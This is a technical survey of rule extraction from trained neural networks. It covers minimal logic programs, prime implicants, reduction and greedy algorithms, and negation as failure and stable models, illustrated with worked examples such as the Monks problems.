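The programs agree on the first four rows, which are the possible inputs. They differ only in the last two, which cannot be real inputs because neither b nor b′ is true. With ordinary negation, the rules h ← a, b and h ← a, ¬b are together equivalent to h ← a on every interpretation, because b is either true or false. If b and b′ are separate atoms, the equivalence holds only when at least one of them is true, a condition the program does not include. Neither of the two longer rules is redundant on its own, so deleting redundant rules will not turn the longer program into the shorter one.

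There are more programs like these. Two pairs of atoms have 16 interpretations, and if h is monotone, its values on the four possible inputs determine its value on 12 of them. The other four are {a}, {a, a′}, {b, b′} and {a′, b, b′}. Monotonicity allows nine ways to assign h values on these four, and each way has its own smallest definite program. Three of the nine programs contain the rule h ← b, b′, which never fires on a real input. The theorem about a single smallest program applies to each of the nine separately, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

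One could choose between the programs by querying the network with b and b′ both off. A network with two input units for b gives an answer for this input, but no training example directly influenced that answer. The choice matters if having both atoms off is later used to mean that b is unknown, as an input of 0 did in Gallant's system. The program h ← a would still correctly conclude h, since b is irrelevant, but the longer program would not.

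### When positive rules are enough

In her thesis *Rule Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks Under Background Knowledge*, co-supervised by Hitzler, Labaf (2017) writes that positive rules can always capture a network exactly "under certain weak preconditions". The only real precondition of her theorem is that the network's function is monotone, and she notes that the theorem fails without it. When she later adds background knowledge to the rules, she also assumes that no atom stands for both an input and an output. The link between monotone functions and definite programs doesn't require this assumption, since Lehmann and colleagues prove the link for programs whose inputs and outputs share the same atoms.

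Whether monotonicity is a weak condition depends on which functions one has in mind. The following counts are for functions with a single output:

| Inputs | All functions | Monotone | Monotone after renaming inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 | 2,170 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | 230,540 |

Renaming works for every function of two inputs except "exclusive or" and its opposite. With five inputs, it works for only about one function in 19,000. But a trained network doesn't compute a function picked at random. In many tasks, each input can push the output in only one direction. For example, another missed payment never makes a borrower safer. Even then, training may produce a network that breaks this pattern somewhere, and Wurm's result means that nobody knows a quick way to rule this out for every network.

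With two atoms for each input, every function meets the condition on its possible inputs, so the precondition is weak in that sense. Labaf mentions layers with one unit for an atom and another for its negation as a way to handle logics with three or four truth values, but her claim about positive rules doesn't rely on them. With the doubled atoms, the possible inputs also no longer determine the single smallest program that she wants to preserve.

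How much negation a program needs also depends on how someone has turned the data into atoms. The Monks problems, a standard set of test tasks, describe 432 cases by six attributes with two to four values each. In the first problem, a case belongs to the class if the attributes a and b have the same value or if e has the value 1. Lehmann and colleagues represent the three values of a with two atoms, a₁ and a₂: both on for the first value, only a₁ on for the second, and a₁ off for the third. Their program needs four rules with 12 literals, four of them negated. If we give each value its own atom, the four rules are definite and have seven literals:

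- class ← a=1, b=1
- class ← a=2, b=2
- class ← a=3, b=3
- class ← e=1

In the second problem, exactly two of the six attributes must have the value 1. With one atom per value and no negation, each rule body must specify all six attributes, because changing an unspecified attribute to or from 1 would change the count. The definite program therefore needs 142 rules, one for each case in the class. Lehmann and colleagues used negation and fewer atoms, and needed 104 rules. Rules that can use the literal ¬(a=1) need only 15, one for each pair of attributes.

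Background knowledge of the kind that Labaf studies can replace this negation. In her example, a network has learned that ripe apples and ripe bananas can be harvested, and the background knowledge states that apples and bananas are fruit. The network's two rules can then be reduced to one, which says that ripe fruit can be harvested. For the second Monks problem, we could add an atom "a is not 1" with two background rules, which derive it from a=2 and from a=3. Doing the same for all six attributes takes 11 background rules. The 15 rules then need no negation, and the whole program has 26 definite rules instead of 142. So a few well-chosen atoms can remove most of the extra rules needed without negation, but someone has to know which atoms to add, and a person who sees only the 142 rules may not guess that the answer depends on the number of 1s.

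### Ordering the inputs

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) presents an extraction method that uses the signs of weights to avoid most of the queries that full exploration makes. The method partially orders the possible inputs from least to most favourable for a given output. On is more favourable than off in a position with a positive weight, and off is more favourable in one with a negative weight. One input ranks above another if it is at least as favourable in every position. The order is only partial because, in many pairs, each input is more favourable than the other in some position.

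Mathieu Guillame-Bert, a student of Krysia Broda's, restates the search in his own terms. Guillame-Bert (2009), in *Connectionist Artificial Neural Networks*, describes it for networks without negative weights, where "more favourable" simply means "more inputs on". For each output, it goes roughly like this:

1. Test the most favourable input. If the output is off there, it is always off and needs no rules.
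2. Test the least favourable input. If the output is on there, it is always on, and a rule with an empty body is enough.
3. Otherwise, search the inputs in between. When one of them switches the output on, skip everything above it, since those inputs also switch it on. When one leaves the output off, skip everything below it.
4. Write a rule for each input that switches the output on, and delete any rule whose body contains the whole body of another.

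The unit h from the earlier example has weights 2, 2, 2 and 3 from a, b, c and d′ and a threshold of 6. The sum is 9 with all four on and 0 with none on, so the search has to continue. We next test the four inputs with three atoms on. {a, b, c} gives exactly 6, which leaves h off, so every smaller set of a, b and c leaves it off too. The other three give 7 and switch h on. Below these, we test {a, d′}, {b, d′} and {c, d′}. Each gives 5 and leaves h off, so {d′} does too. The search takes nine tests instead of sixteen, and the three inputs with a sum of 7 give the three rules.

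The saving varies widely between functions. Suppose an output is on when at least 11 of 20 inputs are on. If a method knows only that the function is monotone, it must test every combination with exactly 10 or 11 inputs on, because changing the output for any one of these would leave the function monotone. That makes 352,716 tests, about a third of what full exploration needs.

Garcez and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks, where this search can be run on the inputs of the whole network. Soundness means that every extracted rule is true of the network, and completeness means that whenever the network switches on an output, some extracted rule does too. Guillame-Bert's complete version accepts only networks without negative weights, but renaming extends the same argument to any output that each input affects in the same direction along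 all its paths.

For example, the search fails on "exclusive or" if one ignores this restriction. It starts with both inputs on, finds h off and concludes that h is always off. It therefore returns no rules, which is wrong for two of the four input combinations. A search that started with both inputs off would find h on for {a}, write h ← a and skip {a, b}, where the rule is wrong. Mayer-Eichberger writes that the method is neither sound nor complete on arbitrary networks, and this example supports his claim for the regular version applied unchanged.

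For other networks, Garcez and colleagues search each regular part separately and join the resulting rules, having shown that every network contains such parts. This makes the method decompositional, whereas for regular networks it only queries the outputs. In an earlier report on the same method, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) say that they had to give up completeness but that the joined rules remain sound. The 2001 paper reports very high fidelity on traditional test problems and practical applications.

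Both properties are hard to keep when hidden units are smooth, because units that each count as off can together switch on an output, as in the earlier example of two units at 0.3. No rule fires in that case.

A sound method has to leave out even more when a weight is negative. Suppose activations run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as on. Suppose also that h has a threshold of 0.2, a weight of 1 from a hidden unit u, and a weight of −1 from another hidden unit v. The obvious rule is h ← u, ¬v. It is correct when u is near 1 and v is near 0, which may be true of nearly all inputs. But if u is at 0.51 and v is at 0.49, the sum is 0.02, which is below the threshold, so h is off. The method must drop the rule unless it can prove that this combination never occurs.

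Threshold units avoid the problem because they are always fully on or fully off. Mayer-Eichberger restricts his method to them and aims for rules that are sound and complete for any feedforward network of such units. For each unit, he computes coalitions, which are sets of literals that keep the unit on regardless of the remaining inputs, and oppositions, which are sets that keep it off. He needs oppositions because turning off a hidden unit with a negative outgoing weight helps turn the output on.

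The parity network with two inputs is small enough to join by hand. Its hidden unit u₁ is on when at least one input is on, and u₂ is on when both are. The output has the rule h ← u₁, ¬u₂. The smallest coalitions of u₁ are {a} and {b}, and the smallest oppositions of u₂ are {¬a} and {¬b}. Joining each coalition with each opposition gives four bodies:

| | ¬a | ¬b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, ¬a (impossible) | a, ¬b |
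| b | ¬a, b | b, ¬b (impossible) |

The two remaining bodies are the rules for "exclusive or". No input of this network has a negative weight, so all the negation in its rules comes from the weight of −1 between u₂ and the output.

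## Why rules with negation have no single smallest form

Many programs can have the same one-step operator, so even an exact extraction method has to choose which one to return. The shortest is a natural choice. Lehmann and colleagues proved in 2005 that a monotone function has exactly one shortest definite program, but that a function whose rules need negation can have several shortest programs. Their 2010 journal version adds experiments.

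### Subsumption and reduced programs

A rule subsumes another with the same head if its body is part of the other's body. For example, h ← a subsumes h ← a, ¬b. Whenever the longer body holds, the shorter one holds too, so deleting the longer rule doesn't change the one-step operator. A program is reduced if none of its rules subsumes another, no body lists a literal twice, and no body contains both an atom and its negation. People usually write reduced programs.

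The size of a program is the number of literals in it. Lehmann and colleagues usually include the heads, but the counts below are for bodies only unless stated otherwise. A program is minimal if no smaller program has the same one-step operator. We can check whether a program is reduced by comparing only its own rules with each other, but whether it is minimal depends on every other equivalent program. A definite program is reduced exactly when it is minimal.

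### The only reduced definite program

Suppose P₁ and P₂ are different reduced definite programs with the same one-step operator. Then one of them, say P₁, has a rule h ← B₁ that the other lacks.

1. Switch on exactly the atoms in B₁. P₁ derives h, so P₂ must derive it too. P₂ therefore has a rule h ← B₂ whose atoms all belong to B₁. Since P₂ lacks the rule h ← B₁, at least one atom of B₁ is missing from B₂.
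2. Now switch on exactly the atoms in B₂. P₂ derives h, so P₁ has a rule h ← B₃ whose atoms all belong to B₂.
3. B₃ is then a smaller part of B₁, so h ← B₃ subsumes h ← B₁. Both rules belong to P₁, which contradicts the assumption that P₁ is reduced.

So there is at most one such program. If the function is monotone, searching the interpretations in order of size always finds it. It is also the smallest definite program for the function, because reducing any other equivalent definite program makes that program smaller and can only lead to this one.

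The paper's proof compares only definite programs, but allowing negation would not reduce the number of literals. For any rule h ← B in the reduced program, h is true when exactly the atoms in B are true, and becomes false if any one of them is made false. Any rule for h that fires on this input must therefore contain every atom of B unnegated, and it can't contain any other unnegated atom. An equivalent program thus needs a separate rule for each B, at least as long as the original.

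The result also applies to functions that become monotone when their inputs are renamed. Every single threshold unit is such a function, so it has only one smallest program, even if that program contains negated atoms. The earlier unit h has no other program as small as its three rules with ¬d. "Exclusive or" is not monotone under any renaming, but it also has only one smallest program. Negation therefore allows several smallest programs but doesn't guarantee them.

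### A function with two smallest programs

With negation, a reduced program may be longer than necessary. The rules p ← q and p ← ¬q do not subsume each other, but together they are equivalent to the single rule p ← with an empty body. This example still has only one smallest program, but Lehmann and colleagues give a function of three atoms that has two smallest programs.

The output p is on for five of the eight interpretations. Four rules are relevant, and they fire as follows:

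| Input | p ← ¬p, ¬r | p ← p, r | p ← ¬p, q | p ← q, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | fires | – | – | – |
| {q} | fires | – | fires | – |
| {q, r} | – | – | fires | fires |
| {p, q, r} | – | fires | – | fires |
| {p, r} | – | fires | – | – |

Suppose p has to be off for the inputs {p}, {r} and {p, q}, and on for the other five combinations of p, q and r. The rules p ← ¬p, ¬r and p ← p, r cover all of those five except {q, r}. Adding either p ← ¬p, q or p ← q, r covers {q, r}, and none of the four rules fires where p has to be off. This gives two programs with six body literals each.

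To show that no smaller program exists, Lehmann and colleagues check every possible body. Each atom can be plain, negated or absent, so there are 27 bodies. A body is unusable if it holds in {p}, {r} or {p, q}. This excludes the empty body and all six bodies with one literal. Of the bodies with two literals, only the four in the table remain, and every usable body with three literals contains one of these four. So each rule needs at least two literals.

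Of the four bodies, only (¬p, ¬r) holds in ∅ and only (p, r) holds in {p, r}, so a minimal program must contain both. These two rules do not turn p on for {q, r}, so a third rule is necessary. Three rules with at least two literals each have at least six literals in total. Both programs have exactly six, so both are minimal.

A function needs at least three inputs to have more than one smallest program. Of the 256 functions with three inputs and a single output, 28 have two smallest programs and the other 228 have one. One of the 28 is Mayer-Eichberger's example, where h is on unless all three inputs are equal. Reversing every literal in his three rules gives the bodies (a, ¬c), (¬b, c) and (¬a, b), which compute the same function.

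With more inputs, the number of smallest programs can be very large. Suppose h is on unless ten inputs are all equal. Arrange the ten atoms in a circle and write one rule for each neighbouring pair, which fires when an atom is on and the next one is off. If the inputs are not all equal, at least one rule fires, so ten rules with two literals each are enough. No smaller program exists, and every circular order works, which gives 9! = 362,880 smallest programs. Swapping inputs never changes the function's output, so the order in any of these programs does not reflect anything the network has learned.

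### Background knowledge

Several answers are also possible without negation if the rules may use background knowledge. Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, show this with a network equivalent to the rules h ← a, c and h ← b, c. In the notation used here, the background knowledge is:

- f ← a
- f ← b
- g ← a, c
- g ← b, c

Given these rules, either h ← f, c or h ← g reproduces the network. Each is a reduced program on its own, although h ← g is shorter.

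In another example, the alternatives are equally long. A network switches on h when n inputs are all on, and the background knowledge derives two atoms from each input. A rule for h can replace each input with either of its two atoms, so there are at least 2ⁿ rules with n literals each, or at least 1,024 rules for ten inputs. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds only when the extracted program has to work without such background knowledge.

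### Prime implicants

Lehmann and colleagues call a body valid for h if h is on in every interpretation where the body holds. They allow a valid body only if removing any literal would make it invalid, so the allowed bodies are the prime implicants. A smallest program uses only these bodies, because any other valid body could be shortened, but it may not need all of them.

Listing all the prime implicants gives a unique answer again, because the list depends only on the function. For the three-atom function, the list contains the four rules in the table, one more than necessary. For the function that is true when its ten inputs are not all equal, it contains 90 rules, although ten are enough. For a monotone function, every prime implicant is necessary, so the complete list is the smallest program.

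To find the allowed bodies, Lehmann and colleagues start with the bodies from full exploration. If two bodies differ only in that one contains an atom and the other its negation, the atom makes no difference, so they add the shorter body without it and mark both longer ones as subsumed. For example, "¬p, ¬q, ¬r" and "¬p, q, ¬r" give "¬p, ¬r". The bodies left unmarked at the end are the allowed ones.

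*Learning Prime Implicant Conditions From Interpretation Transition* works in the opposite direction. It starts with the most general rules and adds conditions until no rule fires where it shouldn't. The resulting rules are prime implicants and don't depend on the order of the atoms or examples. The paper belongs to a line of research called learning from interpretation transition. The task, as *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) explains, is to find a program P from pairs of an interpretation I and its result T_P(I). Full exploration of a network produces such pairs. The pairs can also describe how a system changes from one moment to the next, and Gentet, Tourret and Inoue use a network to learn rules for such systems in *Learning from Interpretation Transition using Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

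Lehmann and colleagues counted the allowed bodies of randomly generated functions with one output, using 1,000 functions for each number of atoms. On average, a random function is on for half of the interpretations, which determines how many rules full exploration would write:

| Atoms | Possible bodies | Valid, average | Allowed, average | Allowed, maximum | Full exploration, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
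| 2 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 81 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 729 | 96.5 | 24.0 | 41 | 32 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 501.7 | 117.5 | 158 | 128 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2,570.4 | 583.8 | 688 | 512 |

Lehmann and colleagues point out that only about 1% of the possible bodies remain at ten atoms. This helps a program that has to search through them, but it helps a reader much less, because there are more allowed bodies than rules from full exploration, and an allowed body still has about eight literals on average instead of ten. For a random function, the complete list of prime implicants is therefore hardly shorter than the truth table. They expect real tasks to follow patterns that lead to fewer and shorter bodies.

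### α-reduction

A program can also be shortened without computing all its prime implicants. α-reduction applies to two rules with the same head, one with an atom q in its body and the other with ¬q. If every other literal in the first body also appears in the second, it deletes ¬q from the second. It does the same with q and ¬q exchanged, and it also deletes subsumed rules, repeated literals and rules whose bodies can never hold.

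Lehmann (2005), in *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, the student thesis behind the two papers, gives this example:

- p ← ¬p, ¬r
- p ← p, ¬q, ¬r

α-reduction changes the longer rule to p ← ¬q, ¬r. To see why this is safe, add the rule p ← ¬p, ¬q, ¬r, which has no effect because p ← ¬p, ¬r subsumes it. The program now derives p from ¬q and ¬r both when p is on and when it is off, so the literal p is unnecessary. The change preserves the one-step operator, though such changes can alter a program's stable models, which the next section introduces.

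The result of α-reduction can depend on the order of its steps. For the three-atom function, full exploration writes one rule for each of the inputs ∅, {q}, {q, r}, {p, q, r} and {p, r}. Neighbours in this list differ in one atom, so α-reduction can combine their rules. If it starts at the two ends, it obtains the bodies ¬p, ¬r and p, r, which leaves only the body ¬p, q, r for the middle input. It can then delete either r or ¬p from that body, and each choice leads to one of the two smallest programs. If it starts in the middle, it can end up with one rule for each of the four neighbouring pairs. It cannot shorten these rules further, although one of them is redundant.

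Lehmann's thesis tries two stronger versions. β-reduction also deletes any rule whose removal leaves the one-step operator unchanged, so it would get rid of the superfluous fourth rule. But it can get stuck on the function that is on unless three inputs are equal, with this program:

- h ← ¬a, c
- h ← a, ¬c
- h ← b, ¬c
- h ← ¬b, c

Each rule is the only one to fire on some input, so β-reduction cannot delete any of them, even though a different set of three rules would be enough. γ-reduction can also replace two rules with one, which solves this case. However, Lehmann gives a function of four atoms where γ-reduction can stop at five rules although four are enough. He considered also replacing three rules with two, but he expected another counterexample, and γ-reduction was already very slow.

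### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm builds a program from nothing, one output at a time. At each step it adds the allowed body that holds in the most interpretations where the output should be on but the program so far leaves it off. If several bodies tie, it chooses one with the fewest literals, and it breaks any remaining tie arbitrarily.

Lehmann and colleagues show with a function of four atoms that this last choice can matter. The output p is on for ten inputs: ∅, {q}, {p, q}, {p, r}, {p, s}, {q, s}, {p, q, r}, {p, r, s}, {q, r, s} and {p, q, r, s}. The function has eight allowed bodies. The body p, r covers four of the ten inputs, and each of the others has three literals and covers two. The algorithm therefore always starts with p, r. After that, four bodies are tied, and two possible runs continue like this:

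| Step | Longer run | New inputs covered | Shorter run | New inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, r | four | p, r | four |
| 2 | ¬p, q, ¬r | {q}, {q, s} | ¬p, ¬r, ¬s | ∅, {q} |
| 3 | ¬p, ¬r, ¬s | ∅ | ¬p, q, s | {q, s}, {q, r, s} |
| 4 | q, ¬r, ¬s | {p, q} | q, ¬r, ¬s | {p, q} |
| 5 | p, ¬q, s | {p, s} | p, ¬q, s | {p, s} |
| 6 | ¬p, q, s | {q, r, s} | – | – |

The longer run gives six rules with 17 body literals, and the shorter one gives five rules with 14, which is the minimum. The two programs differ only in that the longer one has an extra rule with the body ¬p, q, ¬r. This rule looked useful at the second step, but later rules cover both of its inputs. If we deleted redundant rules at the end, both runs would give the same program.

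That repair does not always work. For the function that is on unless its three inputs are all equal, the greedy algorithm can add the same four rules on which β-reduction gets stuck, in the order listed above. None of the four can be removed without changing the function, even though a different program computes it with three rules.

To guarantee a minimal program, Lehmann and colleagues search through combinations of allowed bodies in order of size until one reproduces the function. Choosing the smallest combination that covers all the required inputs is a set-cover problem, for which no known method is always both exact and fast. The researchers say they do not know how hard their particular case is.

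### Experiments

They tried these methods on four small problems:

| Problem | Possible bodies | Valid | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loch Ness monster ("Nessie") | 1,215 | 243 | 5 |
| Monks 1 | 59,049 | 13,689 | 4 |
| Monks 2 | 59,049 | 1,775 | 104 |
| Shuttle landing | 6,561 | 1,363 | 5 |

The Nessie network has five inputs and five outputs. Full exploration gave 72 rules with five literals each, and α-reduction cut these to five rules with one literal each:

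- immortal ← fairy-tale creature
- animal ← ¬fairy-tale creature
- dragon ← animal
- dragon ← immortal
- tourist attraction ← dragon

Lehmann and colleagues used these rules to generate the data. Every output is monotone after renaming, so they form the only smallest program. Any method that finds a smallest program would therefore recover the original rules from a network that learned the data correctly.

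For the first Monks problem, the methods found the four rules given earlier. The second (exactly two attributes with the value 1) took 104 rules, partly because of the encoding. The attributes a, b, d and e have two atoms each, both on for the value 1, so "not 1" means that one or the other is off, and each possibility needs its own rule. The attributes c and f have one atom each, so "not 1" takes only one literal. The 15 pairs of attributes that could have the value 1 then need this many rules:

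| Attributes with the value 1 | Pairs | Rules per pair | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and f | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| One of c and f, and one other | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Neither c nor f | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The search for a minimal program did not finish on this problem because the 104 allowed bodies have 2¹⁰⁴ possible combinations. The search is unnecessary here, though, because all 104 rules are needed. For each body, there is an input where the atoms it negates are off and all others are on, and none of the other 103 bodies holds on that input. The 104 rules therefore form the only smallest program for this encoding.

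The shuttle data concern whether to land a space shuttle manually or automatically. α-reduction stopped at 33 literals, while the allowed bodies gave a program with 21.

In all four problems, the list of allowed bodies was already a smallest program. None of them had two smallest programs, so the experiments don't show how often such ties occur in practice. Only the Nessie rules came from a trained network. For the Monks and shuttle problems, Lehmann and colleagues wrote the initial rules directly from the data.

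The researchers describe their results as "of fundamental nature" and do not claim that the methods are directly useful in practice. All the methods for normal programs start from the complete table of inputs and outputs, so they become impractical as quickly as full exploration does. For very large problems, the researchers expect to need approximations that give up exact equivalence.

In his thesis, Lehmann suggests one such approximation, stopping the greedy algorithm once no remaining body adds more than one new input. The shorter run above would then stop after three rules with eight literals, which agree with the function on 14 of the 16 inputs. The longer run would stop after two rules, which agree on 12. All the errors are omissions, because an allowed body never turns the output on where it should be off.

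## Negation as failure and the meaning of an inactive unit

The rule h ← a, ¬b can fire only when the input unit for b is off. That unit may be off because b is false, because nobody knows whether b is true, or because no rule has derived b. Suppose a network advises doctors with the rule

penicillin ← infection, ¬allergic.

The network receives the same input and gives the same advice whether the unit for "allergic" is off because a test has ruled out the allergy or because nobody has tested the patient. The advice is sound in the first case but may not be in the second.

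### Concluding "not" from a failed search

People often treat "not found" as "false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the example of a travel agent who searches a database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none and tells the client that there are none. The agent knows only that the database lists no such flight. The answer relies on the closed-world assumption that the database is complete, so anything that doesn't follow from it is false. That assumption is reasonable for a timetable, but much less so for a patient's medical history.

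Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, turned the idea into an inference rule that concludes ¬A if every possible proof of A fails. To justify it, he read the rules for an atom as its complete definition. For example, the rules A ← B, C and A ← ¬D together mean that A is true if and only if B and C are both true or D is false. An atom that is the head of no rule is false. The result is called the program's completion. Clark showed that every negated fact derived by his rule follows from the completion. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved that for definite programs the rule also derives every negated fact that follows from the completion.

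Clark's rule and the closed-world assumption differ slightly, as the program p ← p shows. Proving p requires proving p first, so the search never ends and never fails. The program's completion, "p if and only if p", doesn't determine whether p is true either. Clark's rule therefore doesn't yield ¬p, but the closed-world assumption does, because p doesn't follow from the program.

In both cases, new information can overturn a conclusion. If the airline adds a direct flight, the agent has to withdraw the answer. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. A network that isn't monotone behaves the same way, as when switching on "allergic" switches off "penicillin".

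### Two kinds of negation in C-IL2P

C-IL2P can represent both negation as failure and explicit negation. The insertion algorithm represents negation as failure with a negative weight. For explicit negation, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues add a separate unit that is on when an atom A is known to be false. They write explicit negation as ¬A, but here ¬A still means negation as failure, and A′ is the new atom for "A is false". The insertion algorithm treats A′ like any other atom.

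The penicillin rule then has two versions:

- penicillin ← infection, ¬allergic
- penicillin ← infection, allergic′

The hidden unit for the first has weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit for the second has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. For a patient with an infection, their sums are as follows:

| What the records show | allergic | allergic′ | Sum, first rule | Sum, second rule |
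|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy ruled out | off | on | 1 (fires) | 2 (fires) |
| Allergy confirmed | on | off | 0 | 1 |
| No test | off | off | 1 (fires) | 1 |
| Contradictory results | on | on | 0 | 2 (fires) |

The rules give different results for the patient without a test because only the second requires evidence to fire. They also differ when the records contradict each other. In that case the second rule fires because it does not check "allergic", so a system with explicit negation also needs a way to detect contradictions.

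In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added explicit negation to logic programs because ordinary programs cannot deal directly with incomplete information. If a program proves neither an atom nor its explicit negation, Besold and colleagues call the atom "currently indeterminate". They also combine negation as failure with explicit negation in the literal ¬A′, which holds as long as nothing shows that A is false. They use it for obligations that lapse once it is known that nobody can fulfil them.

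Adding the rule A′ ← ¬A applies the closed-world assumption to the atom A alone. With allergic′ ← ¬allergic, for example, an untested patient again counts as not allergic. The doubled atoms that made "exclusive or" definite relied on the same assumption.

### One pass and repeated passes

One-step equivalence compares patterns of on and off, so it doesn't depend on what "off" means to the reader. If every input is set, the network and the rules give the same output for the same pattern. The meaning of "off" does determine whether that output is sensible advice.

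When the outputs become the next inputs, a unit is off because the previous pass did not derive its atom. A rule that contains ¬b then depends on b not having been derived so far, although a later pass may derive b.

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, mention programs for two-person games that illustrate this. A position is winning if the player can move from it to a position that is not winning for the opponent. Suppose a game has three positions, and the only moves are from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Let wₙ mean that position n is winning:

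- w₁ ← ¬w₂
- w₂ ← ¬w₃

With all inputs off, the first pass derives w₁ because w₂ is still off, and w₂ because w₃ is off, which gives {w₁, w₂}. In the second pass w₂ is on, so the first rule no longer fires and the result is {w₂}. Further passes change nothing. This is correct, because a player at position 2 moves to 3 and leaves the opponent without a move, while a player at position 1 can only move to 2, from which the opponent wins.

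When a network feeds its outputs back as inputs, a fact that should remain true needs a rule with an empty body, because the one-step operator drops every atom that no rule derives. Some outputs should not be fed back at all. In the networks that Besold and colleagues build for legal and moral norms, the inputs describe the situation and the outputs represent obligations. If the output "a is obligatory" switched on the input "a is the case", the network would treat every obligation as already fulfilled.

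### Fixed points and stable models

A fixed point of a program P is an interpretation I with T_P(I) = I. A network that reaches such a state stays there. The fixed points, also called supported models, are exactly the interpretations that satisfy Clark's completion, since both conditions require an atom to be true if and only if the body of one of its rules holds.

A fixed point may contain atoms that support only each other. Gelfond and Lifschitz excluded such cases in 1988 with the notion of a stable model. To test whether a set of atoms M is stable:

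1. Delete every rule whose body contains ¬b for some atom b in M.
2. Delete all negated atoms from the remaining rules. This leaves a definite program, the reduct.
3. Starting from ∅, apply the reduct repeatedly until nothing new appears.
4. M is a stable model if the result is M.

The first two steps evaluate the negated atoms against M. The third checks that the rules can derive M starting from the empty set. Applied to M, the reduct derives the same atoms as the original program, so every stable model is also a fixed point.

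Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* reviews an equivalent test that is often quicker by hand. A finite fixed point is stable if we can order its atoms so that each has a rule whose body holds and whose unnegated body atoms all come earlier.

Gelfond and Lifschitz describe stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", a phrase from research on belief. On this reading, as Lifschitz puts it, negation as failure expresses the absence of belief, so ¬b means "b is not believed". Denecker and colleagues use the same stable models but reject this reading. They propose that a stable model represents a way the world might be, so ¬b means "b is false".

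Three small programs show how fixed points, stable models and the behaviour of a network can differ:

| Program | Network started from ∅ | Fixed points | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ← ¬p | ∅, {p}, ∅, {p}, … | none | none |
| p ← ¬q and q ← ¬p | ∅, {p, q}, ∅, {p, q}, … | {p} and {q} | {p} and {q} |
| p ← p | ∅, ∅, … | ∅ and {p} | ∅ |

The first program switches p on whenever p is off, and off whenever p is on. Its completion is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction, as artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out.

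The second program describes a game with two positions and a move from each to the other. To check {p}, we delete q ← ¬p and shorten p ← ¬q to p ←, which gives {p} again. The same check works for {q}, so both are stable models. Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to choose between two such symmetrical models, and their 1988 definition gives a program a meaning only if it has exactly one stable model. Later work also used programs that don't meet this condition. In answer set programming, Lifschitz explains, each stable model is a solution to a search problem.

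A network for this program reaches neither model when it starts from ∅. Both units switch on together because each has the other off, then both switch off together because each has the other on, and this repeats. If p were updated before q, the network would settle at {p}, and in the opposite order it would settle at {q}. The rules don't specify an update order, so they don't determine which model the network should reach.

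In the third program, p stays on if it was on at the start and stays off if it was off, so the network has a one-bit memory. Only ∅ is a stable model, because the reduct is p ← p itself, which derives nothing from ∅. The state {p} only records the starting input, since the rules give no other reason for p.

### The two-atom network again

The two-atom network cycles through ∅, {p} and {q}, so its only fixed point is {p, q}. To test whether {p, q} is stable, we delete the rules p ← ¬p, ¬q and q ← p, ¬q, since both contain ¬q. The remaining two, p ← p, q and q ← p, q, have no negated atoms. Starting from ∅, neither fires, because each requires both p and q. The result is therefore ∅, and {p, q} is not stable. Since every stable model is a fixed point, the program has no stable model.

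The four rules describe the network completely if ¬q means only that the input unit for q is off, but they have no stable model if ¬q means negation as failure. The shorter version, with q ← p in place of the two rules for q, has no stable model either. The network can stay at {p, q} forever, but only because both units were already on.

### How shortening can change the stable models

Shortening doesn't always leave the stable models alone. Take a network with a single atom p whose output is always on. Full exploration gives two rules, p ← p and p ← ¬p. α-reduction notices that p in the body makes no difference and replaces both with p ←. The check takes a few lines:

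| | p ← p and p ← ¬p | p ← |
|---|---|---|
| Output for ∅ | {p} | {p} |
| Output for {p} | {p} | {p} |
| Fixed points | {p} | {p} |
| Reduct for {p} | p ← p | p ← |
| Atoms built from ∅ by the reduct | none | p |
| Stable models | none | {p} |

The two programs are one-step equivalent, and a network for either settles at {p} from any start. Yet the first has no stable model, while the second has one. The first program derives p whether p is true or false, but negation as failure doesn't permit this argument by cases. If we assume p, the rule p ← ¬p no longer applies, and p ← p cannot derive p on its own.

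A program produced by full exploration can never have a stable model other than ∅. Suppose M contains at least one atom. The body of each rule contains every atom, either plain or negated. The reduct for M keeps only rules without negated atoms from M, so every atom of M appears plain in each remaining rule. None of these rules can fire from ∅, so M is not stable. For the network with the rules p ← ¬q and q ← ¬p, full exploration therefore loses both stable models, although its table is correct for every input.

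The difficulty does not arise if no atom appears both in a body and in a head, as when the inputs are symptoms and the outputs are diseases. If we then add the observed inputs as facts, the program has exactly one stable model, which consists of those facts and the outputs of a single pass. One-step equivalent programs give the same outputs, so they also have the same stable model. For an ordinary classifier without feedback, replacing the rules with shorter, one-step equivalent ones therefore leaves the stable model unchanged.

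### Strong equivalence

Two programs with the same stable models may not be interchangeable inside a larger program. *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs* gives the example of p ← and p ← ¬q, which each have the single stable model {p}. If we add the fact q ← to both, the first program has the stable model {p, q} and the second has {q}.

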